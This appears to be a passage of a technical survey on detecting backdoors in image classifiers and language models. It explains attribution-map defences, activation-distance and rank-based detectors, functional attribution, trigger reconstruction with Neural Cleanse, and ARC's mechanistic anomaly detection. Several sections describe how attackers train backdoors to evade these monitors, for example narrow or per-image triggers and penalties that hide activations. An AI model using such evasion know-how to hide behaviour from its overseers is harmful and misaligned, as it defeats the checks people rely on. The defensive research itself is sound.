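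On traffic signs with a fixed trigger, STRIP caught 26% of trojaned inputs and MISA caught 99%, each at its recommended threshold. This comparison somewhat overstates MISA's advantage, because STRIP raised almost no false alarms while MISA flagged 19% of clean signs. But MISA does have a real advantage, because it inserts the trigger at full strength, while STRIP blends images together, which can wash out a trigger that lands on a white part of the other image.

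Kiourti and colleagues also computed maps over the network's intermediate layers, scoring the outputs of internal units instead of pixels. The extracted "trigger" is then a set of internal values, which MISA inserts into the network's processing of the clean images. This made a large difference for some triggers:

| Trigger | Caught with pixel maps | Caught with intermediate-layer maps |
|---|---|---|
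| Patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Photo filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| *False alarms on networks without a backdoor* | 2.8% | 14.7% |

This also increases false alarms fivefold, as shown in the last row. Detection also depends heavily on the choice of layer. On the traffic-sign networks, MISA detected 98.9% of triggered images using one layer and 0.2% using a later one. The owner cannot know in advance which layer will work, so MISA tries them in turn until one flags the image. MISA takes about 90 times as long as classification alone, or 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per image on these small networks.

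### Removing the region without a verdict

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) purifies every image without deciding whether it contains a trigger, because a car approaching a junction needs a label for what is ahead more than a warning about a possible trigger. It computes the Grad-CAM map, replaces the most influential region with a grey box, and fills in the box with a generative model. The classifier then labels the repaired image.

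The generative model learns by filling holes of random size and position in ordinary images, which need no labels. During training, two other networks classify images as real or repaired, one from the whole image and the other from the filled-in part, and the model learns to make repairs that they classify as real. The repair is necessary because leaving the grey box in place lowers accuracy by up to ten percentage points. The defender removes as much of the image as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean test images below about 2%.

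Before purification, the attack succeeded on every triggered image in all four tasks. With Februus, the results were as follows:

| Task | ASR | Clean accuracy, before → after | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.79% → 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.78% → 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.04% → 95.60% | 96.98% |
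| Faces | 0.00% | 91.86% → 91.79% | 91.78% |

The last column is the strongest evidence here. Oddly, on both sets of traffic signs, the network did better on purified triggered images than on purified clean ones, likely because the cut removes the sticker from a triggered sign but removes part of what the network uses to recognize a clean one.

Februus takes between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for driving. Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet would take 2.5 seconds with an efficient implementation, while Doan and colleagues report 23.3 seconds for it on the face task.

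Both Grad-CAM and integrated gradients need access to the model's internals. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published in September 2026, does not, because it repaints one region of the image at a time and only checks whether the label changes. A general-purpose segmentation model draws the regions, and TRIM ignores any that cover more than a quarter of the image. In one example, a patch makes the network classify a stop sign as "turn left". Repainting individual letters or parts of the pole does not change that label, but repainting the patch restores "stop".

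TRIM lowered the average ASR across five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% to 3.8%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten classes of larger photographs, the ASR fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. Clean accuracy therefore fell by about five or six percentage points with TRIM and by less than two with Februus, although the two teams used different networks and attacks.

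Other settings can reduce clean accuracy much more. In one test on the larger photographs, raising the share of candidate regions that TRIM may repaint from 15% to 50% cut clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and also raised the ASR. With high-quality repainting, TRIM takes about seven seconds per large image at first. It gets faster with use because it stores which regions it has labeled harmless or suspicious and applies the same label to similar ones. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, only a tenth of the regions still needed repainting. TRIM could presumably repeat a wrong label in the same way.

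### Is the trigger where the model looked?

The reasoning behind these defences is that the trigger is where the model looked. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The trigger occupies a small part of the image.
2. The trigger produced the attacker's label by itself.
3. The region that the defence singles out is the one that produced the label.
4. On a clean image, the region singled out would not force its label onto other images (for detection), or the classifier can manage without it (for removal).

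The first premise is false for a colour filter or a warp. Pixel maps detected 0.3% of filtered images and none of the smooth patterns. Maps of intermediate layers restore detection, but they identify internal units, not a region of the image to cut out. So the owner can reject a filtered image but can't purify it with Februus's method.

TRIM cut the ASR of a blended trigger to about 6%, which seems to contradict this. However, the triggers in that comparison measured 3 × 3 pixels, so the blended trigger was apparently a faint patch, not a cartoon blended over the whole image.

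Large patches cause a milder version of the same problem. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, Februus still held the ASR to 1.9%, but only 80.6% of the repaired signs got the right label. SentiNet could miss partly transparent patches that covered more than about 35% of the image, while the attack still worked 90% of the time. Doan and colleagues reply that people would notice such a large trigger, which is fair for a sticker on a road sign but less persuasive for images that no person looks at.

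The second premise fails for a backdoor that affects only some classes, because the label then depends on the sticker and the sign together. A function that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose illustrates the problem. Let the output be $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1 = 1$ is the strength of the evidence for a stop sign, $x_2 = 3$ is the strength of the sticker, and the baseline is zero for both. The output is 1, and it would be 0 if either were absent. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the sign and none to the sticker. Another reasonable method, which averages over the orders in which the two could appear, gives each of them half. Real networks are more complicated, but there may be no single correct way to divide the credit.

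The paste test can also miss these backdoors. Doan and colleagues planted one in a face-recognition network that was meant to work on 50 of 170 people. It succeeded on 98% of those people's faces and at most 17.7% of other faces. If a defender pasted a perfectly extracted trigger onto faces drawn evenly from all 170 people, at most about 41% would flip, which is below MISA's threshold of half. For a trigger that affects only stop signs among 43 kinds of sign, the figure would be near 2%.

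Februus did not need the trigger to work on other faces, but it still left an attack success rate (ASR) of 15%. Triggers generated separately for each image evade the paste test because they need not work on other images. TRIM doesn't use that test, but one such attack still had an ASR of 16% against it.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) provides direct evidence against the third premise. It describes a network built so that it could not use the lower part of the image. Grad-CAM and most related methods still gave positive scores to that part. This can happen because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, averaged over all positions, and applies it everywhere, including at positions that the later layers do not use.

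Kiourti and colleagues found that, on a traffic-sign network with a square trigger, extracting the trigger with Grad-CAM caught 70.7% of triggered images, compared with 100% for MISA's finer maps. In one of their examples, a threshold of 0.8, which Februus used for German signs, removed clean parts of the image and missed most of the trigger. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.00% ASR that Doan and colleagues report for the same dataset, though differences between the networks may explain it.

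Integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only method of its type that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements, such as treating two interchangeable pixels alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the type of method and the path from the baseline in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues also admit that they could not think of an experiment that distinguishes a misleading map from a misbehaving model. A defender who sees a strange map has the same difficulty telling whether the map or the model is at fault.

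An unreliable attribution map does less damage if the defense tests the region it highlights. If the map highlights a harmless patch of sky, SentiNet and MISA paste that patch onto other images and raise no alarm because the classifier's predictions don't change. But this test can't recover a trigger that the map missed. Februus doesn't test the region, so when the map is wrong, it repaints the sky and leaves the trigger in the image it passes to the classifier.

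The fourth premise holds up better than expected. Many clean images owe their label to one small object, such as a traffic light in a street scene, and the map correctly highlights it. Chou and colleagues argue that a small genuine object rarely overrides the content of another picture, whereas attackers design triggers to do so. Their false alarm rate of 0.3% on faces supports this argument, but the rate is 13% on stop signs because the region is too coarse. A large enough picture of a real toaster also makes a network classify the image as "toaster", and the distinction between an object and an attack is then unclear.

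Removal depends more heavily on this premise. If Februus or TRIM paints over the traffic light, it removes the evidence for the correct label. TRIM wrongly flagged between 3% and 6% of clean images in tests of four unusual attacks. The stop-sign example is little help in judging this risk, because the patch kept the prediction at "turn left" as the letters were removed. A clean sign has no patch, so losing a letter might change the prediction.

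An attacker who knows about the map can try to keep the trigger out of it. Chou and colleagues optimised adversarial patches to both fool the network and stay dim in Grad-CAM, but only about 10% did. Doan and colleagues gave the attacker control of training and penalised the network for bright maps on triggered images. A strong penalty hid the trigger but reduced the attack success rate and the clean accuracy. The network's average confidence also fell below 20%, which an owner would notice. Kiourti and colleagues expect similar difficulties for an attack on MISA but did not try one.

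## Comparing an input with trusted examples inside the model

Attribution maps are little help when the trigger is a warp or a colour filter. The defender can instead compare how the network processes the suspect image with how it processes a trusted set, a small collection of clean images on which the defender assumes the network behaves normally. If the network labels a new photograph "speed limit" but processes it quite differently from genuine speed limit signs in the trusted set, the label is suspect, even if the photograph looks ordinary.

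### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, set this out as a general problem and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has computed but does not output.) In every trusted example, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames. The model correctly predicts that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, but the usual explanation no longer holds, so a mechanistic anomaly detector should flag the case.

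Let $f(x)$ be a number that the model computes for an input $x$, such as its score for "speed limit", and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be the average of that number over the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the detector should work out how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the same causes that make $f$ vary within the trusted set. The rest of the difference is the anomaly. ARC admitted that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Instead of such a definition, the detectors below use a distance, a ranking or a correlation.

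A mechanistic anomaly is unusual processing inside the network, which can occur without an unusual image. A photograph of a stop sign covered in wet snow is unusual, but the network may still recognise the octagon and the lettering as it always does. A slightly warped photograph looks ordinary to many people, yet in a network with the matching backdoor the warp determines the output. An anomaly can also occur when the output is correct. If a backdoor makes the network label every sign with a yellow square as "speed limit", and somebody puts the square on a real speed limit sign, an accuracy check finds no error even though the network may have relied on the square.

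ARC recommends backdoors as a test case because the experimenter plants the abnormal mechanism and so knows exactly when it is active. It also proposes a harder version, in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor. Few experiments in this field meet that standard.

### Measuring distance between activations

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. The simplest detectors record the activations of clean images and measure how far a new image lies from them. Straight-line distance is a poor measure, because some activations vary much more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute it for each class $c$:

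$$d_c(x)^2 = (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, and $\mu_c$ is the average of $h(x)$ over clean images of class $c$. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair, pooled over all classes. The suspicion score is the distance to the nearest class.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one that responds to a white rectangle and one that responds to black digits. Over clean speed limit signs, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, because a sharp close-up raises both and a distant, blurry sign lowers both. For an image with activations $a$ and $b$, the formula becomes

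$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}.$$

An unusually sharp photograph of a speed limit sign might have the activations (2, 2), which gives $d^2 = 4.4$ and a distance of 2.1. A triggered image might have (1, −1), which gives $d^2 = 10$ and a distance of 3.2. The triggered image's straight-line distance from the average is only half that of the sharp photograph. Each of its activations is well within the normal range, but the combination is unusual because clean signs rarely produce a strong rectangle activation with a weak digit activation.

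Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they could detect photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images passed. Using the distance at the last layer before the output, they detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% when checking only whether the network's top probability was low. Combining several layers and slightly adjusting the pixels before each measurement raised the figure to 96.4%. At the same setting, the method detected 95.8% of images from one strong adversarial attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector.

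### Following an image through the layers

A triggered stop sign still looks like a stop sign, and the early layers of a network respond mostly to shapes and textures. Its activations should therefore start out close to those of other stop signs and move towards speed limit signs only in later layers. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, built a detector called TED that looks for this change of company:

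1. Classify the image and note the predicted label.
2. At each layer, sort the trusted images by how close their activations are to those of the new image.
3. Find the closest trusted image that belongs to the predicted class and record its place in the order.
4. Compare the resulting sequence of ranks, one per layer, with the sequences for trusted images. TED summarises how the trusted sequences vary with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and flags a sequence that doesn't fit.

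With 300 trusted signs, a genuine speed limit sign might produce the ranks 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, because other speed limit signs are its closest neighbours in almost every layer. The stop sign with the yellow square might produce 35, 60, 48, 5, 1. Both images have rank 1 at the last layer, so a detector that examined only that layer would miss the attack. Mo and colleagues use ranks because they can be compared across layers, whereas a distance of 10 may be large in one layer and small in another.

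The TED paper tests the method against a new attack that makes a separate trigger for each image and works only on images from one class. Narrow backdoors like this defeat detectors that rely on blending or pasting. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught none of the triggered images and SentiNet caught 6.75%, while TED caught all of them and wrongly flagged 5.5% of clean images. TED also caught every triggered image in tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs, with false alarm rates near 5%.

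Mo and colleagues also added triggers to images from the other classes, where the backdoor has no effect. Beatrix, an earlier detector that examines how activations vary together, flagged 47% of these images on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs. TED flagged 4% and 0.9%. By ARC's definition, TED was right not to flag the rest, because the network handled them normally despite the trigger.

TED performs much worse when trusted images are scarce. *TED++* tested it against nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and measured an average AUROC of 0.870 with twenty trusted images per class, 0.830 with five and 0.692 with two. A ranking always puts some trusted image nearest, so an image can get a good rank even when it is far from every trusted image. *TED++* adds a distance limit. If the nearest trusted image of the predicted class is farther away than nearby trusted images of that class usually are from one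 another, the new image gets the worst possible rank. With this change, the average AUROC rose to 0.967 with five images per class and 0.946 with two. In the same tests, STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC did no better than guessing against Mo and colleagues' narrow attack, all scoring between 0.48 and 0.50.

The two papers report conflicting results for the original TED against a fixed sticker that works on only one class. Mo and colleagues caught 95% of images with this kind of trigger on CIFAR-10, with 0.75% false alarms, while *TED++* reports an AUROC of only 0.743 with twenty trusted images per class. Mo and colleagues generally used about a hundred per class on CIFAR-10, which may account for some of the gap.

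### When the trace disappears

Detectors that use distances or rankings work only if abnormal processing changes the activations in a way they can distinguish from normal variation. An attacker who controls training can try to remove this difference, for example by penalising the network when its activations for triggered images differ from those for clean images of the target class.

Mo and colleagues tried three such penalties on a digit classifier, and TED still caught every triggered image. They then mislabelled a growing share of the clean images from the class under attack, so that the triggered images would be grouped with clean ones. TED's detection rate stayed at 100% until the share passed 20%. At 50% it had dropped to half, but by then the network was also misclassifying half of the clean images in the target class, which an owner would notice. But *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that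 TED can be vulnerable to backdoors that deliberately distort the pattern of neighbours it relies on.

Adversarial images can leave no clear trace inside a network even when nobody has trained it to hide one. In an exploratory 2024 experiment by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images on an ordinary image classifier with an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. It did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist adversarial attack. This may be because an adversarial pattern has to imitate the target class more thoroughly, both inside the network and in the output, to fool a resistant classifier.

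EleutherAI also tried a form of attribution. It estimated how much the output would change if parts of an image's activations took their average values, then applied the Mahalanobis distance to those estimated effects. This did slightly better than chance at most layers of the resistant classifier, but the results varied greatly between layers of the ordinary one. The experiment covered only two models, and the advantage over chance was too small to be useful in practice. Still, it suggested that how a network's internal parts affect its answer might provide information that the activations alone do not.

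### Attributing an answer to trusted images

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, instead of using activations. Suppose a random change damages the part of the network that recognises black digits. The network's confidence in "speed limit" falls for every genuine speed limit sign, but it should stay about the same for a stop sign that gets that label because of a sticker. Over many random changes, the network's confidence will rise and fall together for the genuine signs and follow a different pattern for the stop sign.

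The idea comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how one training example affects a model. For a training example $z$ and some measured behaviour $\phi$ of the model, the classical formula is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z; w^*).$$

$w^*$ is the trained weights, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the intended label a high probability. The gradients $\nabla$ describe how $\phi$ and $\ell$ change as each weight changes. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. For a network with millions of weights, $H$ is far too large to invert and usually has no inverse.

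A newer version avoids the matrix. It draws many sets of weights from around $w^*$ and takes the covariance of $\ell$ and $\phi$ over these draws, with a minus sign. Keenan and colleagues adapt this version to judge new images. They compare each new image with trusted images in place of training images, and, since nobody knows the new image's true label, they compute its loss for the label that the network predicted. The procedure has five steps:

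1. Split the clean images into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a trusted set for comparison.
2. Starting from $w^*$, take a long series of small random steps:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

3. After each step, record the loss of every trusted image and of the new image.
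4. Compute the correlation between the new image's series of losses and that of each trusted image.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the image if the score is low.

In the formula, $L_B$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ images from the sampling set, which contains $n$ images. The gradient of this loss keeps the network working on clean images. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The step size is set by $\epsilon$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards a low loss. On image models, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250, which left 1,750 losses per image.

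Five made-up draws are enough to show the calculation:

| Image | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted speed limit sign | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| New, clean speed limit sign | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New stop sign with the sticker | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the mean from the trusted sign's losses leaves −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0. For the clean sign, the differences are −0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying them draw by draw and adding up gives 0.09. The squared differences add up to 0.10 for each of the two signs, so the correlation is

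$$\rho = \frac{0.09}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.10}} = 0.9.$$

For the sign with the sticker, the differences are −0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0.4. The products add up to 0.02 and the squares to 0.40, which gives a correlation of $0.02/\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.40} = 0.1$.

Keenan and colleagues use correlation because the losses of anomalous images tend to swing widely, which inflates the covariance. In the example, the covariance is 0.018 for the clean sign and 0.004 for the triggered one. If the triggered sign's losses swung ten times as far, its covariance would rise to 0.04, making it look more normal than the clean sign, but its correlation would still be 0.1.

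Keenan and colleagues also tried the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when two series differ in mean or spread. It is 0.72 for the clean sign and 0.06 for the triggered one. Accounting for these differences can help because triggered images tend to have higher average losses once the weights start to change. They suggest that the backdoor is more fragile under such changes than the features the network uses for natural images. STRIP and SCALE-UP rely on triggers being unusually robust to changes in the image, so a backdoor may withstand those changes and still be fragile when the weights change.

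The last step combines the correlations with all the trusted images. A plain average works, but a clean speed limit sign's low correlations with other kinds of sign pull its average down. Suppose its mean correlation is 0.6 with trusted speed limit signs, 0.05 with stop signs and 0.1 with warning signs. Its average over the three classes is 0.25, which is hard to tell apart from the average of a triggered image that has a correlation of 0.2 with every class. Class-wise aggregation averages within each class and keeps only the highest result, so the clean sign scores 0.6 and the triggered image scores 0.2.

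On a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a blended image, the class-wise score reached an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.984 for the plain average. The method also did better on average than seven other defences on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image models.

### Why a backdoor should lie in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the low correlations, based on the shape of the loss on clean images. A small change to the weights raises this loss steeply in a few directions, which they call sharp, but hardly affects it in most others, which are flat. A backdoor has to preserve accuracy on clean images, or the owner will notice it. Changes in sharp directions would alter the answers on those images, so the backdoor should lie mostly in flat directions.

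For small changes to the weights, the covariance of the losses of two images $z$ and $z'$ is approximately

$$\nabla\ell(z)^\top\, \Sigma_w\, \nabla\ell(z'), \qquad \Sigma_w = (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1},$$

where $H_T$ describes the curvature of the loss on trusted images and $I$ is the identity matrix. The random steps go farther in flat directions than in sharp ones, and $\Sigma_w$ weights each direction accordingly. If clean images have gradients only in sharp directions and triggered images only in flat ones, the product is zero.

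For example, a network might have two weights, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1. If the loss has a curvature of 99 in one direction and 0 in the other, $\Sigma_w$ scales those directions by 1/100 and 1. If the gradients are (10, 0) for a trusted image, (8, 0) for a clean one and (0, 2) for a triggered one, the trusted image has a correlation of 1 with the clean image and 0 with the triggered one.

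Real gradients are less cleanly divided between the two directions. If the trusted image's gradient is (10, 0.5) and the triggered image's is (1, 2), their correlation rises to 0.49. Most of that comes from the trusted image's small component in the flat direction, because the method weights flat directions a hundred times as heavily. The method therefore needs clean gradients to stay largely out of the flat directions, or at least to point a different way from triggered gradients there.

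Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for this more realistic case. Let $R$ be the trusted images' overlap with clean gradients divided by their overlap with triggered gradients, and let $A$ measure how much more triggered gradients lie in flat directions than clean gradients do. Detection works if $R^2A > 1$, assuming the gradients being compared never point in opposite directions.

They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole curvature matrix. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the energy (the squared length) of the clean gradients, while the triggered gradients needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. This fits the theory well, but $R^2A$ was only 1.15, so the condition held by a small margin. Keenan and colleagues concede that the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks and use it for intuition.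 The network in their main image experiments is nearly a thousand times larger, and the theory has not been checked at that size.

The argument may also be weaker for a backdoor that affects only stop signs, because a triggered stop sign probably shares some of its processing with clean ones. The image attacks that Keenan and colleagues tested all turn every other class into the target class, so there is no direct evidence that functional attribution detects narrow backdoors in image models, as there is for TED.

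Keenan and colleagues also did not test an image classifier with a backdoor trained to evade detection. They did test such a backdoor in a language model, using a training penalty that pushed the activations for triggered prompts towards normal values, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.660 for a Mahalanobis detector, 0.910 for TED and 1.000 for functional attribution. But the penalty targeted activations, whereas an attacker who knew about functional attribution would try to make the losses of triggered inputs vary with those of trusted ones. They did not test that attack.

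### Out-of-distribution and adversarial images

The flat-direction argument assumes an attacker who must keep clean accuracy high, so it does not explain why the method should detect snow or adversarial patterns. Keenan and colleagues nevertheless ran clean, triggered, adversarial and out-of-distribution images through one backdoored CIFAR-10 network and mapped them so that images with highly correlated losses were close together. The images grouped mainly by class. Within the classes, adversarial images formed their own clusters, triggered images were well separated from clean images of the target class, and images of house numbers were far from everything else.

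For a proper out-of-distribution benchmark, they tracked how far all the class probabilities moved from their original values, because the network often divides its probability among several classes for such images. "Near" images resemble the training photographs and "far" ones do not. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
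| Functional attribution, one image at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, all images together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours among activations | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

Functional attribution performs respectably here, but the results give little reason to do the extra computation. When it is applied to one image at a time, the highest class probability does slightly better in three of the four columns and requires no extra computation. The Mahalanobis distance comes last in every column, far below the near-perfect scores that Lee and colleagues reported for their full method in 2018.

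The results on adversarial images look stronger. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor, the AUROC was 0.982 and 0.972 against two strong attacks and 0.880 and 0.888 against two others. But these scores come from the version that compares the test images with one another as well as with the trusted set, so several images made by the same attack make each other easier to detect. A hospital could use this version to review a month of scans, but it wouldn't work in a car that has to recognize a sign as it approaches. Keenan and colleagues also did not repeat the test on a network trained to resist adversarial images, the case in which EleutherAI's activation detector failed.

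### What the trusted set has to guarantee

All these detectors define normal behaviour by the trusted set, so correct labels aren't enough to make that set trustworthy. A speed limit sign with a yellow square on it is labelled correctly and the model classifies it correctly, so a person checking labels would leave it in. The detector would then treat reliance on the square as normal.

Keenan and colleagues measured how contaminated trusted images affect detection on the CIFAR-10 network with the blended trigger. When 1% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the class-wise AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5% it was 0.878. The plain average held up better, with an AUROC of 0.931 at 5%. The class-wise score is probably more sensitive because it keeps only the highest correlation, so one contaminated class can make a triggered image look normal. Trusted images with a trigger that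 this network had not learned had almost no effect, even at 5%.

Poor image quality in the trusted set can do more harm than a few triggers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every trusted image cut the class-wise AUROC to 0.717 but left the plain average at 0.985. An owner whose trusted images come from a worse camera than the deployed one should therefore be wary of the class-wise version.

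The trusted set can be small. The class-wise score still reached 0.988 with 50 images, five per class, and using more than 250 images improved it little. However, the sampling set in these experiments was much larger, with 2,500 clean images for CIFAR-10.

It is harder to make sure that the set covers everything legitimate. If it contains no temporary road signs, the network's sound way of recognising them may count as an anomaly. Some evidence suggests that detectors can cope with such gaps. Mo and colleagues built TED's reference set from ten classes of photographs and tested it on ten others, where TED caught 93.5% of triggered images with 3.5% false alarms. When *TED++* left 40% of the CIFAR-10 classes out of its reference set, its average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880. It treated an image from a missing class as belonging to the most probable remaining class. Neither experiment shows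 what happens with a rare but valid kind of image within a class the set covers.

### The cost of a check

Functional attribution took 25 minutes to judge 12,000 images on a modern data-centre graphics card, or about 120 milliseconds per image. On the same card, TeCo took 64 milliseconds per image and STRIP took 3. Cutting the number of draws from 2,000 to about 250 reduces functional attribution's time to roughly 15 milliseconds per image, with little loss of accuracy in the one setting where Keenan and colleagues varied that number.

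These are averages over a large batch, and checking a single image would require running the whole series of random steps first. But the steps do not depend on the new image, so the owner could run them in advance and store the resulting copies of the network. For the network in these experiments, 250 copies would take up about 11 gigabytes. Each new image would then need 250 extra classifications, two and a half times as many as STRIP makes with its usual 100 blends.

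Keenan and colleagues therefore see their method as a complement to detectors that read activations, which usually need only one pass through the network. They envisage a fast, sensitive activation monitor that passes suspicious images to functional attribution for confirmation. This would keep the average computation per image low and remove many false alarms. But if an attacker has erased the trace from the activations, the monitor would miss it, and functional attribution would never run on the images that most need it. To catch those images, the owner would have to run functional attribution on every input or on a random sample of those the monitor lets through.

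## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Functional attribution needs hundreds of extra classifications for every image, though nearly all images are harmless. The owner can instead do the heavy computation once, by searching the model for a trigger before any suspect image arrives. Checking a new image for a known trigger then takes little computation. The search also helps show whether the model has a backdoor at all, which input-level detectors do not establish.

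### The smallest pattern that changes every label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) based such a search on the observation that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. In a clean network, a single pattern that gets every traffic sign classified as "speed limit" has to be large, because it must outweigh whatever each picture shows, but in the backdoored network the yellow square is enough. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

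The search describes a trigger as a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, as in the formula for a sticker, but now both are unknown. For each class $t$, it looks for the pair that minimises

$$\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\, f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p)\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

$X$ is a set of clean images, and $\ell$ is the loss for class $t$. The size of the mask, $|m|$, is the sum of its values. Each value can be any number from 0 to 1, so the search can improve the mask by gradient descent. Without the penalty on size, the search could cover every image with a picture of a speed limit sign. The search keeps adjusting $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, so that the pattern still changes the label of more than 99% of the images.

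This gives one mask size per class. To find an outlier among them, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. Suppose a network has ten classes with mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 and 80, and their median is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826 puts this on the same scale as the standard deviation of a normal curve and gives about 7.4. The anomaly index of the first class is

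$$\frac{|20-100|}{1.4826\times 5}\approx 10.8.$$

An index above 2 marks a class as backdoored only if its mask is unusually small. The class with a mask of 90 has an index of 1.3 and passes. An ordinary standard deviation would separate the classes less clearly, because the outlier would raise it to about 25. The first class would then be only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, along with a clean version of each. The highest index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The test always flagged the attacker's class, but in a face network with 1,283 classes it also flagged 23 untargeted classes. If mask sizes followed a normal curve, about 29 of 1,283 classes would fall below the threshold by chance, so some false positives are likely in a model with that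 many classes. The full search of this network took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Searching every class briefly, then completing the search only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison, cut that to 1.3 hours.

### Using the recovered trigger as a filter

The recovered pattern is rarely an exact copy of the trigger. On four networks with a white square as the trigger, the search found the right position but usually a smaller shape, since the penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. One square covered 576 pixels, and its recovered mask had a size of 171. On two other face networks, the attacker had designed the triggers to excite particular neurons. Each recovered pattern was in a different place from the trigger and looked nothing like it, but still activated the backdoor.

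A filter that compared pixels would therefore miss many triggered images. Wang and colleagues compare neurons instead:

1. Run clean images through the network with and without the recovered trigger, and record the activations in the second-to-last layer.
2. Keep the 1% of neurons whose activation differs most between the two.
3. For each new image, average the activations of these neurons, and flag the image if the average exceeds a threshold chosen on clean images.

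On the traffic-sign network, the average was 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the recovered trigger and 304 for images with the real one. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images on each of the four white-square networks. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% on the two face networks with specially designed triggers, probably because the real and recovered triggers affect the neurons differently.

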